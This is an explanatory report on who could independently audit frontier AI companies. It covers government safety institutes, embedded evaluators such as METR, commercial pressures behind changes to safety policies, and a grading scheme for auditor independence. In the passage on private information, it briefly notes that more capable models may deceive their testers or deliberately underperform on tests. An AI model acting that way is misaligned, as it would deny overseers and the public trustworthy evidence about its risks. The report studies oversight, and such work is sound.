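# Independent audit institutions for AI: what they require and who could build them

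## What an audit is and who checks AI companies now

In an audit, a party that did not do the work checks claims or conduct against stated criteria and reports a conclusion that other people can rely on. For example, in the familiar yearly audit of company accounts, a company prepares its figures, an accounting firm examines them, and investors who will never see the ledgers use the result when deciding whether to buy shares. Outside examiners also check food producers, aircraft makers and manufacturers of electrical goods, under rules that differ considerably between industries.

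Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They have no settled arrangement of this kind. Each publishes claims about the safety of its models, the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Customers, insurers and governments have to decide how far to believe these claims, but some of the evidence is confidential for good reason, and much of it takes an expert to interpret. In late 2026, the companies still mostly decide who examines their systems, what the examiners see and what the public reads afterwards.

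### The parties and the parts of an audit

An audit involves three parties. The auditor examines a company, called the auditee, and relying parties act on the auditor's conclusion. A relying party could be a hospital buying software, an insurer pricing a policy, a regulator, or a member of the public. Audits are done for relying parties, even though they often have no contract with the auditor. A good audit gives them assurance, which is justified confidence in something they cannot check themselves.

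Suppose a company announces that its new model will not help a novice make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, uses almost the same sentence as an example of a safety claim. An auditor first needs criteria for who counts as a novice and how much help is too much, given that textbooks and search engines already exist. The auditor then gathers test results, records of how the safeguards behaved, and interviews with the staff who built them. Some of this evidence will be weaker than it looks. For example, as the Forum points out, a quiz about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology and reveal little about whether the model could carry someone through the steps of building a weapon. Finally, the auditor decides whether the evidence supports the claim and writes a report giving the reasons, the version of the model, the dates,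 and whatever the auditor could not see.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set a more demanding standard for frontier AI companies. They want outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information to verify the companies' safety and security claims and to judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. They report that auditing in this full sense did not exist as of December 2025. The closest example they found was a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They place that review on the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale for how much confidence an audit supports.

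### What an audit is not

In *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) complains that people often use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and so expect different things from the same exercise. Here is how each activity would apply to the weapon claim.

| Activity | What happens to the claim | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
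| Evaluation | Testers question the model about pathogens and laboratory methods, or compare novices who have the model with novices who do not | A measurement |
| Red-teaming | Testers play the attacker and try to get round the safeguards | A record of which attacks worked |
| Audit | An auditor weighs test results, records and interviews against stated criteria | A reasoned conclusion for relying parties |
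| Certification | A certifier decides whether the model or the company meets a published standard | A certificate or mark |
| Government inspection | Officials use legal powers to obtain records and compare them with a legal duty | A finding that the state can enforce |
| Consultancy | Experts help the company to build better safeguards | Advice to a client |
| Public criticism | A journalist, academic or campaigner tries the product, reads what the company has published and disputes the claim | An article, a paper or a score |

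People most often confuse audits with evaluations. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. A dangerous-capability test generates a fact, while analysis means reading the company's whole case and deciding whether the facts support its conclusion, which may require quite different skills. Buck sees little reason for the people who try to break into a company's computers to work in the same organisation as the people who write the overall assessment, and finds it odd that well-known papers, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, combine the two kinds of work.

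An auditor who only reads the company's own tests is limited to the tests the company chose, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures. This is a reason to let auditors order new tests, but it doesn't show that they must run the tests themselves, and their paper allows for subcontractors.

Red-teaming has two purposes that call for different people. Bogen points out that searching for unforeseen harms works best with a wide range of testers who can explore freely, while testing a particular safeguard needs specialists. For the weapon claim, a week of failed attacks by amateurs would show very little about what a trained biologist could extract.

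A consultant who designed the company's filter cannot audit it, because they would be checking their own work. Certification faces a different obstacle, since there is nothing to certify against. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that technical standards for frontier capability tests do not yet exist, and Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, found in September 2026 that nobody had settled what a rigorous AI audit involves.

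Public criticism is at the bottom of the table, but outsiders with an ordinary account can use it to refute a safety claim. Suppose a company claims that its model won't produce useful weapon instructions. If a reporter gets the model to produce some, and a competent scientist confirms that they are useful, the claim is false, whatever the company's own tests found. Outsiders can hardly ever give a buyer or an insurer the confirmation they are looking for, though, because even a thousand refusals would not prove the claim true.

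### Distance from the company

Auditors also differ in how far they stand from the company they examine. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, distinguish the developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and outsiders independent of the developer, such as public bodies, publicly appointed auditors, academics and civil society groups. (They use "audit" broadly enough to take in exploratory evaluations.)

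Internal reviewers see the most, and see it earliest. Those from a different department may technically meet the definition, since they did not do the work. But people outside the company still have little reason to rely on them, because these reviewers answer to the same management that wants to release the model. External reviewers chosen by the company bring a new perspective and have some reputation of their own to protect, but they face pressure to please the company because it can pick someone else next time. Reviewers the company did not choose are free of that pressure, but they usually know far less about what happens inside the company.

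Job titles are a poor guide to which of these one is looking at. Bogen suggests asking who controls which systems are examined, what questions the examiners may ask, and how much of what they find they may disclose, if any. Asking these questions separately for each stage of the audit also helps. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence, and different people can do each. A company might write the pathogen test itself, hire an outside laboratory to run it, and leave its own safety team to decide whether the score was acceptable. It could then truthfully announce that external experts had tested the model, even though its own staff had made the judgement that matters to a relying party.

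The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, describes three functions for outside assessors. They may confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, try methods of their own, or provide the developer with expertise and extra staff. Confirming the developer's work can come close to an audit, but providing expertise and staff is closer to consultancy, and the Forum says it has less to do with evaluating safety claims. Developers choose when to bring assessors in and how deeply they may investigate.

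### Government institutes

Among outsiders, government bodies have the best claim to independence from AI companies, and two matter most here. The British government set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI says it is a directorate of a government department and that it researches advanced AI and develops and tests ways to reduce its risks. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

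Both institutes test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. In checking the weapon claim, a government tester also has an advantage that few others can match, because some of the relevant knowledge is classified. But the institutes mostly do evaluations, in which they measure what a model can do and tell the developer. They do not routinely assess a company's claims against agreed criteria and issue a conclusion for outsiders to rely on.

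They also cannot require companies to give them access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. According to Computer Weekly, a committee of MPs raised concerns in 2024 about reports that the institute could not get some models for testing, despite promises developers had made at the Bletchley Park summit the year before.

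In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers at AISI until US agencies had done their own reviews. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), it wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. The British regained access after 17 days. Neither company had fallen out with AISI, which shows that an institute relying on companies' consent also needs the consent of their home government.

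The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of statutory access to models and of independent verification of safety claims. The committee points out that AISI is not a regulator and that nothing guarantees a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one. In the weapon example, AISI could conclude that the safeguards are too weak, and the company could still release the model.

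The American institute has a similar legal footing but a weaker position. It works through voluntary agreements with the major developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes these agreements as covering national security risks, focusing on areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. An executive order of June 2026 set up a wider federal testing framework but kept it voluntary, and Tech Policy Press reported that the order's text rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The administration finished the framework in August, but in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the public still could not read it.

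Funding and political independence are further difficulties. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The US centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and funding. Both could happen, but the end of publication is the more immediate loss for anyone relying on the centre's tests, because results that nobody outside government can read give the public no assurance.

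Giving inspectors more legal power would not fix the gaps in the science they rely on. AISI says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Researchers disagree about how much of the auditing governments should do themselves. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work at organisations that assess AI systems, prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and that no single institution should hold all the power of oversight. Stein and colleagues would involve public bodies directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need inside access, and leave governance audits,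 security audits and tests from the outside largely to a supervised private market.

Stein and colleagues base this on nine American auditing regimes. Public bodies were more involved where the possible harm to third parties was high, the risks uncertain, the information sensitive and the checking expensive. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in every stage. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors. The study shows where governments have stepped in, but it did not measure which regimes worked better, so it leaves open whether they were right to. The two camps may disagree less than they seem to about the weapon claim, because the information is dangerous in itself and the people at risk have no connection to the company. That is the sort of case where Stein and colleagues would want the state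 involved.

### Everyone else

Internal teams do most of the checking within the companies. They test whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and then whether the safeguards are good enough. They have access because they are employees.

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and commercial firms such as Faculty AI need the company's consent to examine anything that an ordinary customer could not see. Brundage and colleagues found that companies usually grant this access through one-off contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Even favoured outsiders are mostly limited to sending the model prompts and reading its answers. They see one version, and the company may update the system the following week without inviting them back. The document that a company publishes alongside a new model sometimes mentions outside testers without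 naming them, so readers cannot question them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems, again by agreement. A newer proposal is to embed evaluators inside the company with access close to an employee's. They would see much more, but would still need the company's consent. A later section covers laws that require audits, which are recent.

Academics and journalists need the least permission, but neither group has a general right to inspect a frontier AI company. Most academics study the public product through an account that the company could in principle close. They don't need the company's permission to study a released open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters. Journalists also use leaked documents and talk to employees who are willing to speak.

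Several groups also publish scores for the companies using only public information. When a company discloses nothing about its security, these groups face an awkward choice between giving it a bad mark and making a best guess. AI Lab Watch, one such project, at first marked Google down for its silence. Buck recalls that some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the ratings less credible.

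## The argument that oversight needs people outside commercial incentives

On 25 May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the Vatican, where Pope Leo XIV was presenting an encyclical (a formal papal letter) about AI. Anthropic published the speech as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026). Olah said that every frontier AI company, including Anthropic, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He listed the pressure to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition. He thought these would always influence people inside the companies, however sincere, so it was "enormously important that there be people outside those incentives".

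Olah made the argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. Frontier AI companies are under pressures that can push them towards unsafe decisions.
2. Good intentions do not remove these pressures.
3. The companies hold most of the facts that anyone would need to judge their decisions.
4. Reliable judgement therefore needs people who are free of the pressures.
5. At present, such people can mostly do this work only with the companies' permission.

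Olah did not discuss who holds the facts or who gives permission to examine them. Writers on auditing address both questions, and without their answers the argument supports having critics of AI companies but has little bearing on auditors.

### Competition and safety promises

The best evidence of commercial pressure is in AI companies' own safety policies, where they promise certain safeguards before they train or release dangerous models. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

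This makes some sense, because holding back a second dangerous model protects fewer people once the first is on sale. But it also lets the least careful company loosen the rules for a more careful one, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time, and The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Still, OpenAI only reserved the right to loosen its rules, which is weaker evidence than a company dropping a promise.

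Anthropic dropped one in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had tied levels of AI capability to required safeguards, and, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed itself to pausing development if it fell behind on them. The new version no longer contained that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high.
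- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

The company was blunter about its rivals with journalists. Firstpost quotes a statement to Business Insider that cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

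Competition was only part of the reason Anthropic changed its policy. A company with no rivals would have found the thresholds just as ambiguous and the strictest security just as hard to build, but it could have waited. The old policy called for a pause when safeguards were missing, and pausing was unattractive largely because everyone else would carry on. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the purely competitive explanation oversimplified, though not wrong, and reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. The revision loosened some commitments, but in it Anthropic also promised regular public reports on risk and, in some circumstances, outside review of them.

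People who work at the companies describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which described each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories had a reason to stress this pressure, because they were asking the US government for help with slowing down together, but they are also best placed to know about it.

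Companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has at many points given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But the argument for outside oversight holds even if companies give in only sometimes, on decisions that matter.

### Why good intentions are not enough

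Nobody can measure a company's sincerity, but Anthropic is a useful case because even its critics often accept that it is sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that he believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but thinks Amodei's concern about safety comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf points out that Amodei is not worried enough to delay taking the company public.

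Amodei's account of his strategy suggests why sincerity may give so little protection. He wants Anthropic to start what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices at one company spread to the others, and he says this works better if Anthropic is in the lead. Anyone who believes this has a conscientious reason to want the company to stay ahead, and investors want the same thing for a different reason. People inside the company must find it very hard to tell which reason is behind a particular decision to release a model.

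Internal safety teams do not solve the problem either. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow what they check, or to approve a model early so it can launch on time, and they warn that close-knit groups tend to suppress doubts. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and can therefore overrule even a safety team with perfect judgement.

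### What the companies know

Suppose two AI companies both claim that their models will not help anyone build a weapon, but one has spent heavily on safeguards and the other almost nothing. If customers can't tell the difference, they will pay both companies the same, and the careful company will have a reason to cut its safeguards to save money. This problem, known as adverse selection, can arise when sellers know more than buyers. Brundage and colleagues warn that the market for frontier AI is prone to it and argue that audits would let careful companies prove that they are careful.

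They also expect private information to become more important. Companies already withhold some details that could help attackers, and they may use their most dangerous systems only internally or give selected customers versions with fewer safeguards. More capable models may also deceive their testers or deliberately do badly on tests, so an outsider who sees only their answers would learn less.

A recent case shows how much access can matter. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that included a section on the risks of AI automating AI research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read a private version of the report together with extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had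 already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public report could have criticized the reasoning as thin, but would have struggled to judge with any confidence whether the models had crossed the threshold.

AI companies know more about their risks than anyone outside does, but they don't have all the answers, and their files may not contain enough to settle questions about those risks. Olah told his audience that developers grow AI models rather than engineer them as they would a bridge, and that the results remain mysterious in important ways even to the people who train them. Anthropic's trouble with its thresholds is an example of this limited understanding.

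### Working by permission

METR had this access because Anthropic granted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team had started by mid-October. The company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

METR also studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

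The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report, and White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The company may be right about the danger of helping its rivals, but the committee cannot check.

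Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that such monitoring does not work without the threat of heavy fines. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Karpf and Gyges are right about the present arrangement, but Amodei also calls on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI was backing a bill in Congress to do so.

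Compulsory access would not settle what happens after a bad result. Miranda Bogen told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. She wants measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to the relevant people outside the company, a duty to fix what the testers find, and a clear division of responsibility. The five-step argument concerns reliable judgement, but a company can ignore a reliable judgement if nobody has the power to act on it.

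### Could the market do the job?

One objection is that companies already have selfish reasons to be safe. Amodei, for example, says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect. Anthropic also says that its first scaling policy, in 2023, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months.

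These forces are probably real, but recruits and customers can only reward what they can see. They can read a published safety policy but can't easily tell whether the safeguards behind it would stop a determined attacker, so a company that cares mainly about its reputation will put its money into what is visible. Companies can also influence each other to be less careful, as happened when OpenAI left itself room to respond to less careful rivals and Anthropic dropped its pledge. Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Audits would help his strategy by giving people better evidence of safety to reward.

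Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. A person who has never used a chatbot could die in an attack that someone planned with a chatbot's help. Consumer choice will not prevent this kind of harm, which is part of why Stein and colleagues want governments involved.

Liability is a more serious answer, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it does to strangers has a reason to prevent it. Karpf cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, could do much more to hold AI companies liable. But courts impose liability only after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the standard of care for deploying frontier AI remains unsettled, and some insurers have excluded AI-related harms altogether. Tougher liability would be welcome,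 and it would make audits more valuable, since a company that may have to defend its decisions in court will want independent evidence that it took care.

### Could governments do it alone?

Governments do not sell AI models, and only they can force a company to open its files. The existing institutes are limited partly by law and funding, both of which a determined legislature could change. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff to audit AI, as they do for nuclear safety.

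However, hiring would not remove a government's own interests. Olah's list of pressures includes geopolitics, and *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by AI company employees, says that countries, like companies, feel unable to slow down alone. A government that wants its national companies to beat foreign ones has a motive to go easy on them, even if it has no commercial incentive in the narrow sense. Brundage and colleagues therefore have good reason to want the work shared among institutions that have different incentives and fail in different ways. This is a better reason to involve private auditors than the usual complaint that officials are slow, because it would apply even to a government that worked quickly.

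### Outsiders have interests too

Gyges's attack on METR is polemical, but much of it rests on things METR has disclosed. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR has worked from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which is worth money. It has about 35 staff, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders, Gyges says, are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. The essay's charge that Amodei intends to sabotage oversight goes far beyond this evidence, but an accountant with such ties to a client would need to explain them.

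Karpf also sees a problem with pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators sit beside these employees and do similar work for a fifth of the pay, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, he thinks the money will come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic.

Examiners without commercial incentives still have other interests that can bias their judgement. An organisation founded to warn of catastrophe may find it awkward to report that a model is safe. An academic gains more from a surprising result than from a dull one, a campaign group needs supporters, and a church has doctrines and a reputation to protect.

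A frontier company has an interest in releasing its models, and that interest biases its judgment in the same direction on nearly every safety question. Outsiders have more varied interests, so a group of them is harder to sway than any one of them, provided their interests really do differ. That is a reason to worry when evaluators share friends, funders and former employers, as Karpf suggests they do in the "very small world" of AI safety. METR thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold, which suggests that close ties don't prevent all disagreement. The evidence is modest, though, because METR also agreed with the company that the risk was low.

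### An interested speaker

Olah has interests of his own. When he spoke, Anthropic was in talks to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion, according to The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage*. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, so it benefits when its co-founder speaks humbly beside the pope. His admission also did Anthropic little harm, since he said that every frontier company had the same problem. Karpf makes a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals, which would have governments require the whole industry to do the kind of testing that Anthropic already does.

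This is a good reason to give the speech little weight as evidence, but not to reject the argument, because anyone can examine the changed policies and the redacted report, whatever Olah's motives were. A speaker with a stake in the outcome deserves more suspicion when proposing a remedy, because a company can easily keep calling for critics while keeping its files closed.

### Critics and auditors

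Olah called for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing" and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". He did not mention audits, either in Anthropic's text of the speech or in the Vatican's version, *Address by Christopher Olah* (2026). Reports of the speech can easily blur the difference between criticism and audits, because the term "outside scrutiny" covers both.

A critic needs the freedom to speak, enough knowledge to be worth hearing, and a way to get attention. An auditor needs access to private evidence, criteria for judging it, and the skill to apply them, and usually has to accept some confidentiality in return for that access. If companies face pressures that good intentions cannot remove, that is enough reason to want critics. The case for auditors also depends on the companies holding facts that critics cannot get.

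Critics can address questions that auditors cannot. Olah named three matters on which he wanted the Church to speak: the duty to the world's poor if AI displaces workers on a very large scale, what a flourishing human life would look like alongside AI, and the nature of the models themselves. No auditor could examine these, because there are no agreed criteria for judging them and the answers are not in a company's files. He ended by referring to people "who can see what we, from inside, cannot". He meant a kind of moral distance, which an evaluator working inside the company might gradually lose.

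The change to Anthropic's policy in February 2026 illustrates how auditors and outside critics differ. An auditor who checked the company against its new policy might have found that it complied, since the policy no longer contained the promise to pause. Outsiders who had read both versions could see without special access that the promise was gone, and they complained loudly. But they could not have found out whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold under either version. A company that writes its own criteria therefore needs both critics to argue about the criteria and auditors to check whether it meets them.

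### Can an auditor make a profit?

The phrase "outside commercial incentives" seems too strong, because taken literally it would exclude every accounting firm and testing laboratory that hopes to make money. The pressures in the argument come from the race to build and sell frontier AI. A profitable laboratory can be outside that race, and a nonprofit can be caught up in it if its access, computing power or next grant depends on a frontier company. Brundage and colleagues accept both kinds of auditor, but worry about auditors depending on their clients. They cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts proved fraudulent, as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

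Anthropic similarly says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its own first choice of evaluator seems to conflict with this standard. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither yet existed.

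Accenture has many other clients, so it could probably survive losing Anthropic's fees. But it would still have to consider its other business with Anthropic before publishing a damaging report. The objection to Accenture rests on these business ties, and would apply just as strongly if Accenture were a charity.

Elon Musk proposed in September 2026, according to Rubio-Licht, that the leading American and Chinese developers should test each other's models before release. A rival has the expertise and doesn't need the auditee's money, but it might exaggerate a competitor's faults to slow it down, or overlook them in the hope of lenient treatment in return. Its results could be useful evidence, but an auditor's income should not depend on the company it audits or on which developer wins the AI race.

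For-profit auditors can meet that standard in principle, but it is difficult because there are so few frontier AI companies. A firm that audited only these companies would soon draw most of its income from three or four clients, and losing even one would hurt it badly. A nonprofit that depended on the same fees would have the same problem. A later section describes experiments on auditors' pay that bear on how much this matters.

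## What independence means and how it can be graded

In September 2026, some of the largest AI companies signed a White House accord that calls on them to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a business interest in stricter rules, but she is right that two companies could keep the same promise with very different examiners.

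Calling an auditor independent means little without saying from whom and in what respect. An auditor can depend most obviously on the auditee, but also on the auditee's rivals, a government or a funder. For example, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that one of its embedded assessors would be Goodfire, a company in which its rival Anthropic had invested the year before. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but an OpenAI customer would want to know about the investment.

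An auditor can depend on any of these parties in at least six respects:

- **Money:** who pays the auditor, and what else the auditor sells to them. A later section weighs the evidence on payment.
- **Appointment:** who chose the auditor and who can replace it. Even if a pooled fund paid the bill, a company that still picked its own auditor could pick a gentle one.
- **Career:** where the examiners used to work, and where they hope to work next.
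- **Social ties:** friendships, marriages and shared offices.
- **Beliefs about risk:** an auditor who agrees with the company about which dangers are real may never look for the others.
- **Political control:** whether officials can direct the work or bury the result, as critics fear they could at the American government's testing centre.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

An auditor is independent in fact if nothing improper influences its judgement. It is independent in appearance if an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect such influence. Those who rely on an audit can check only the appearance of independence, because nobody can observe whether an auditor softened a sentence to please a client.

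METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Its staff write down each conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes this test in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* and doubts that METR and similar organisations pass it. He asks how people would feel about an oil industry whose investors also funded the charities that set up its inspectors.

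The comparison is fair about appearance, but it does not show that any particular finding was wrong, and Bak-Coleman says his point is about the structure, not anyone's intentions. METR's test also has a weakness, which is that its staff have to imagine the reasonable outsider. People who have worked for years among friends from AI companies may find such ties more normal than a stranger would, so it would be better to ask some actual strangers.

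### Three grades from 0 to 3

Professional codes usually treat independence as a yes-or-no matter. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) instead placed evaluations on a spectrum, according to how independent they were of the developer. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) proposed a more exact scheme, which grades the answers to three questions. The scheme is meant for audits of AI agents, which are systems that plan and use software tools with little supervision, such as one that checks a company's invoices. Auditors increasingly use AI agents too, so it covers both the agents being audited and those doing the auditing.

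| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | Do auditor and auditee share AI components? | Could someone have altered the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | Same model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The evidence is the system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different version of the model, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The provider keeps the logs and could rewrite them |
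| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee engages and pays | A different model family, supplier and tools, with at most a shared cloud host | Signatures and an outside witness reveal any later change |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared trained component, and a separate route to the data | Protected hardware certifies which code made the records, so the provider cannot invent them |

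An auditor that will not disclose which AI components it uses can get no more than a 1 on the middle question.

The top grade for evidence relies on a kind of technology that was already used in a 2026 test. Evaluators who test a model over the internet normally reveal their questions to the model's owner. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini using certified hardware that hid the prompts from Google and Google's confidential material from the evaluators. The evaluators still had to trust Google for part of the process.

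### Why the lowest grade counts

Ghanem and Al-Bander take the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade. Suppose a regulator appoints and pays an auditor, who then runs the auditee's own model over the auditee's account of itself. The grades are 3, 0 and 0, so the audit gets a 0 overall, whereas an average would give it a 1.

Their reason is that anyone who wants an undeserved pass needs to find only one weak point. An auditor whom the company controls can sign a false conclusion no matter how good the evidence is. An honest auditor who relies on the company's model will tend to miss what that model missed. Forged logs can fool even an honest auditor with excellent tools.

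Ghanem and Al-Bander also compared ways of combining the grades, using assumed figures for how often each kind of audit would catch and report a fault. Averaging overstated the audit's worst-case performance in 92% of the 64 possible combinations, compared with 27% for taking the lowest grade and 16% for multiplying the three grades. However, multiplying undervalued more audits. This is a strong case against averaging and a modest one for the lowest grade, which they keep partly because it is easy to read and shows where the audit is weakest.

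The lowest grade can still rank audits wrongly, because a 2 on one question is not worth the same as a 2 on another. An internal team that uses entirely different AI components and certified records gets an overall grade of 1 because it is internal. Yet in the model, it catches and reports about 52% of the faults it is worst at finding, compared with 46% for an audit that gets a 2 on all three questions. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. The percentages follow from their assumptions, and nobody has yet measured real audits this way.

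### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

The middle question matters because a second opinion is worth little if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose that two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are unrelated, both miss 20% of 20%, which is 4%. If their errors are related, the formula is:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the reviewers' misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical, if the miss rates are equal). With both rates at 0.2, the square root is 0.16. The share of faults that both reviewers miss is therefore 4% at a correlation of 0, 12% at 0.5 and 20% at 1.

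If two reviewers each miss 200 of the same 1,000 faults, the second catches 160 of the faults the first missed when their errors are unrelated, 80 when their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and none when the correlation is 1.

Hiring more reviewers helps less than one might hope. If every pair among n reviewers has the same correlation, they are worth this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

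At a correlation of 0.5, nine reviewers count as only 1.8 independent reviewers, and a thousand count as just under two.

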